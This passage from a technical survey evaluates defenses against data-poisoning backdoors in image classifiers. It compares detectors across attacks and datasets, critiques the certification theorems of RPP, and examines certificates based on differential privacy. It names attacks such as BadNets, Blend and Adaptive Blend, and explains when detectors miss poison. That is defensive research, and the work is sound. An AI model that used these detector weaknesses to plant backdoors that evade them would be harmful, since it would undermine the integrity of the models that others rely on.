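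Some in-training defenses divide the data, but the division would not always help a human reviewer. Zhao and Wressnegger measured such divisions for six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. The half of the data that the decoupling defense set aside was only 12% poison on average. Under the Blend attack, that half contained 42% of the poison, less than a random half would. HARVEY's list was 66% poison and contained nearly all of the poison, so HARVEY combines features of both families.

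The time needed to repeat a defense for every model varies widely between defenses. By Zhao and Wressnegger's timings, training ten CIFAR-10 models with ABL would take about 5.6 hours, the same as cleaning the data once with HARVEY and then training nine more ordinary models. The decoupling defense would take about 190 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, training a single model with decoupling took 114 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for ordinary training.

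### Rankings that change with the test

In the November 2026 paper on SCR, Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors in 30 tests, with 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They averaged ten runs per test and counted a recall below 80% as a failure.

| Detector | What it examines | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-100 | Recall, Tiny ImageNet | Failures in 30 tests |
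|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Predictions while random parts of the network are switched off | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 12 |
| SCAn | Variation around each class's typical representation | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% | 13 |
| Beatrix | Higher-order statistics of activations | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% | 16 |
| SAM-Beatrix | The same, after training that amplifies the backdoor | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% | 14 |
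| FLARE | Representations from several layers | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% | 17 |
| AGPD | Directions of activation gradients | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% | 12 |
| Confusion training | Labels that remain predictable | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | Distance after robust whitening | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 11 |
| SCR | Shifts that trusted samples can't explain | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0 |

After SCR, the best method is SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, SAM-Beatrix on CIFAR-100 and confusion training on Tiny ImageNet. The order also changes between attacks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, PSBD found all the BadNets poison, while Beatrix found 62%. Against BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses a meaningful visual attribute as its trigger, PSBD found 0.2% and Beatrix found 90%.

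For in-training defenses, the choice of network can decide the outcome. Besides ABL, decoupling and HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger tested two other defenses. D-ST sorts samples by how much their features change when the image is transformed, and CBD trains a clean network to share as little as possible with a backdoored one. These are some of the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Attack | Small Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 |
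|---|---|---|---|
| D-ST | BadNets | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Decoupling | Trojan pattern | 14.2% | 100.0% |
| CBD | Blend | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| CBD | A different trigger for each image | 1.0% | 69.1% |
| ABL | WaNet | 4.1% | 55.8% |

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the same researchers later found that repeated runs of one defense can range from complete success to complete failure.

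The amount of poison can also change how the methods rank, although neither comparison varied that amount separately. In the clean-label tests by Hayase and colleagues, the spectral score did better than activation clustering with 250 perturbed images but worse with 125.

*RPP* (February 2026) examines another condition, unequal class sizes. In its tests on CIFAR-10, one class keeps all its images and the other nine shrink by a factor ρ. The attacker relabels images from the small classes as members of the large one. The table gives recall, averaged over the ten attacks in the paper.

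| Detector | Equal classes | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 65% | 24% | 5% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 15% | 0% |
| ABL, used as a detector | 61% | 1% | 0% |
| Confusion training | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| ASSET | 82% | 8% | 5% |
| RPP | 95% | 71% | 59% |

Confusion training drops from second place to below spectral signatures. One explanation in the paper is that a network trained on such data assigns most images to the large class, so clean images of that class also keep a low loss.

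But shrinking nine classes also shrinks the dataset, from 50,000 images to about 5,450 at ρ = 100. If the tests used the 0.3% poisoning rate of the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiments, the number of poisoned images fell from 150 to about 16, which may explain part of the decline.

Studies also disagree about the same attack on the same dataset. For Adaptive Patch on balanced CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures and activation clustering missed nearly all the poison, but *RPP* reports recalls of 85.9% and 91.7% for these methods. Different amounts of poison could explain much of the gap, since both methods are very sensitive to the amount.

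In all three comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the paper's own method has the best average result. Their evidence about older methods' weaknesses is more useful than the exact size of each new method's lead.

### Why a detector needs assumptions

The conclusion of Khaddaj and colleagues in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a detector can't tell a trigger from a rare natural feature without assumptions, rests on three premises:

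1. To a network, a trigger is a feature like any other. It is a pattern that appears in some training samples and helps to predict their label.
2. Ordinary data also contain rare features that predict a label.
3. The detector sees only the dataset and whatever it computes from it.

Suppose that 250 photographs in the class "cat" show cats with hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the photographs may come from a website for people who dress up their pets. If both cases produce the same dataset, a detector must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the dataset doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

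The conclusion follows from the premises, so how widely it applies depends on how often they hold. The first premise fits the experiments well, since networks learn triggers in the same way as other features and often faster.

The second premise holds easily for clean-label poison but is less convincing for 250 stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit". A careless annotator could produce them, but anyone who knows what a stop sign looks like would still consider the labels wrong. Natural features as conspicuous as a trigger also seem to be uncommon in standard datasets, since Yang and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran SCR on unpoisoned ones. But other detectors raise false alarms on clean data, and datasets drawn from many sources probably contain more such features than CIFAR-10.

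Defenders can avoid the third premise by using outside information, such as trusted samples or provenance records, but these require their own assumptions, for example that the trusted samples are clean.

A defender may also not need to know the attacker's intent. A network that treats every hat as evidence of a cat has a fault even if nobody planted it. Removing the photographs that cause the fault would correct it, but would also leave the network with no examples of cats in hats. If the photographs were the only examples of a rare tumor, losing them could be worse than leaving the fault in place.

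Khaddaj and colleagues choose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training sample with that feature changes the network's output on other samples with it. If g(k) is the average output for the correct label of such samples when the training set contains k others, the strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

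Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in equally many samples. To measure strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each training sample affects the prediction for every other sample. Each poisoned sample should strongly shift the predictions for the other poisoned samples toward their labels, so the algorithm searches for the group of samples with the largest total effect on one another and removes the samples most likely to belong to it. They prove that this identifies the poison if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough.

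This makes the assumption explicit, but an attacker can still try to violate it. Adaptive Blend, for example, trains the network on partial triggers, which should make the trigger a weaker feature. The assumption could also fail if a natural feature, such as the town's inventory sticker, is as strong as the trigger.

### What RPP guarantees

RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. *RPP* describes it as a certified detector of poisoned samples. It relies on the observation that a trigger usually keeps working under random noise, while predictions for clean images change more. The method runs as follows:

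1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Add random noise to a sample three times and record how the network's class probabilities change.
3. For each noisy copy, take the largest change in any class probability, and average the three values. This average is the sample's score.
4. Score 100 trusted samples in the same way and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of their scores.
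5. Flag every suspect sample at or below the threshold.

The paper states two guarantees. The first limits false alarms. For n trusted samples and a chosen error rate α, the probability that the detector flags a clean sample is at most

α + 1/(n + 1).

For α = 5% and n = 100, this is about 6%. If a new clean sample is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 trusted ones, it has a 6 in 101 chance of being among the six lowest. The result doesn't depend on the amount of poison or on the trigger, and it doesn't measure how much poison the detector finds.

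The measured false positive rates were often much higher, ranging from 1.2% to 31.2% across four datasets with BadNets and these settings. Chance can't explain a rate of 31%, because in theory the rate varies between sets of 100 trusted samples with a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points.

The assumption of equal ranks must therefore have failed. One likely reason is that the class proportions of the trusted samples didn't match those of the training data. When they did match, the rates ranged from 0.5% to 13.7%. Another possible reason is that the network had trained on the suspect samples but not on the trusted ones, so the two groups weren't interchangeable.

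The second guarantee concerns detection. Let δ be the change that the trigger makes to an image and ‖δ‖ its size, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Theorem 5.1 states that the detector is certain to find a poisoned sample if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The network assigns the triggered image to the target class with probability p, and assigns the noisy image without the trigger to that class with probability at most q. The paper uses the detection threshold as an estimate of ζ, an upper limit on the poisoned sample's score.

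The proof, however, shows the converse of this statement. It shows that a small trigger stops working under noise, so the sample's score must be high. Any sample that scores below the threshold therefore has a trigger at least as large as the formula requires. But a large trigger could also stop working under noise, and the sample would then score high and escape detection.

If σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the formula gives about 1.26. The proof shows that a sample with a trigger smaller than this will escape detection, while one with a larger trigger may or may not be detected. A defender couldn't apply the condition to an unknown attack, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger and the target class.

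The theorem also sets no limit on the amount of poison. It takes p as given, so it applies only once the network has learned the backdoor. The experiments support RPP better than the theorem does. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP found 89% to 99% of the poison in each of the ten attacks. In another test, the attacker weakened the trigger and raised the poisoning rate to 10% of the dataset to compensate. RPP found 99.7% of the poison with classes of equal size but only 46.5% at ρ = 200.

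### Certificates from differential privacy

Another kind of guarantee covers the model's predictions rather than the training samples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) certifies that a prediction stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to R training samples and also changes the test input by a limited amount.

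The simplest version splits the training data into N parts and trains one network on each. The networks then vote. An added sample ends up in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the first and second class, the result is safe as long as

p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N.

For example, if 80 of 100 networks vote "stop" and 15 vote "speed limit", no attacker could have changed the outcome by adding 32 or fewer samples. Even a unanimous vote of 100 networks is certified against at most 49 added samples.

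This guarantee holds for a trigger of any size, but it only guarantees that if the stickered stop sign receives a certified "stop", the same procedure would also have answered "stop" without the R poisoned samples. If the vote is too close, there is no guarantee.

The joint certificate promises more: the stickered sign receives the same answer as the sign without the sticker. It requires adding random noise to the test image, and it covers only small triggers. In the example with 80% and 15%, now measured over random choices of both network and noise, the paper's formula gives these limits:

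| Added training samples | Largest certified trigger, as a multiple of the noise level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.02 |

In one set of MNIST experiments, the noise level and the largest change to the test image were both 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1. Inverting four pixels, as Du and colleagues did for their trigger, is a change of size 2, so such certificates don't cover even the simplest visible triggers.

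DP-SGD can replace the voting networks. Its certificate uses the privacy profile δ(ε), which gives the smallest δ for every ε instead of a single pair of values. For each combination of added and removed samples that total R, the following must hold:

max_ε e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes over the randomness of training. Using the whole profile gives stronger certificates than earlier methods based on coarser privacy measures. The paper also corrects one of those methods, which assumed that a group of samples can affect a training step no more than a single sample can.

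The CIFAR-10 experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used eight epochs with strong noise. With those settings and the same 80% and 15%, the paper's approximation for large noise gives a certificate against about 19 added or removed images, or 0.04% of the dataset. Most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier used at least 125 images.

These certificates don't identify poisoned samples, and they require a lot of computation. Estimating p₁ and p₂ for DP-SGD requires training many networks on the same data. The certificates also cover only some of a model's correct predictions. *RPP* reports that in a test of the voting method on CIFAR-10, with 50 networks and nine changed labels, only 56.2% of test images received a prediction that was both correct and certified. At ρ = 200, the share fell to 14.8%.
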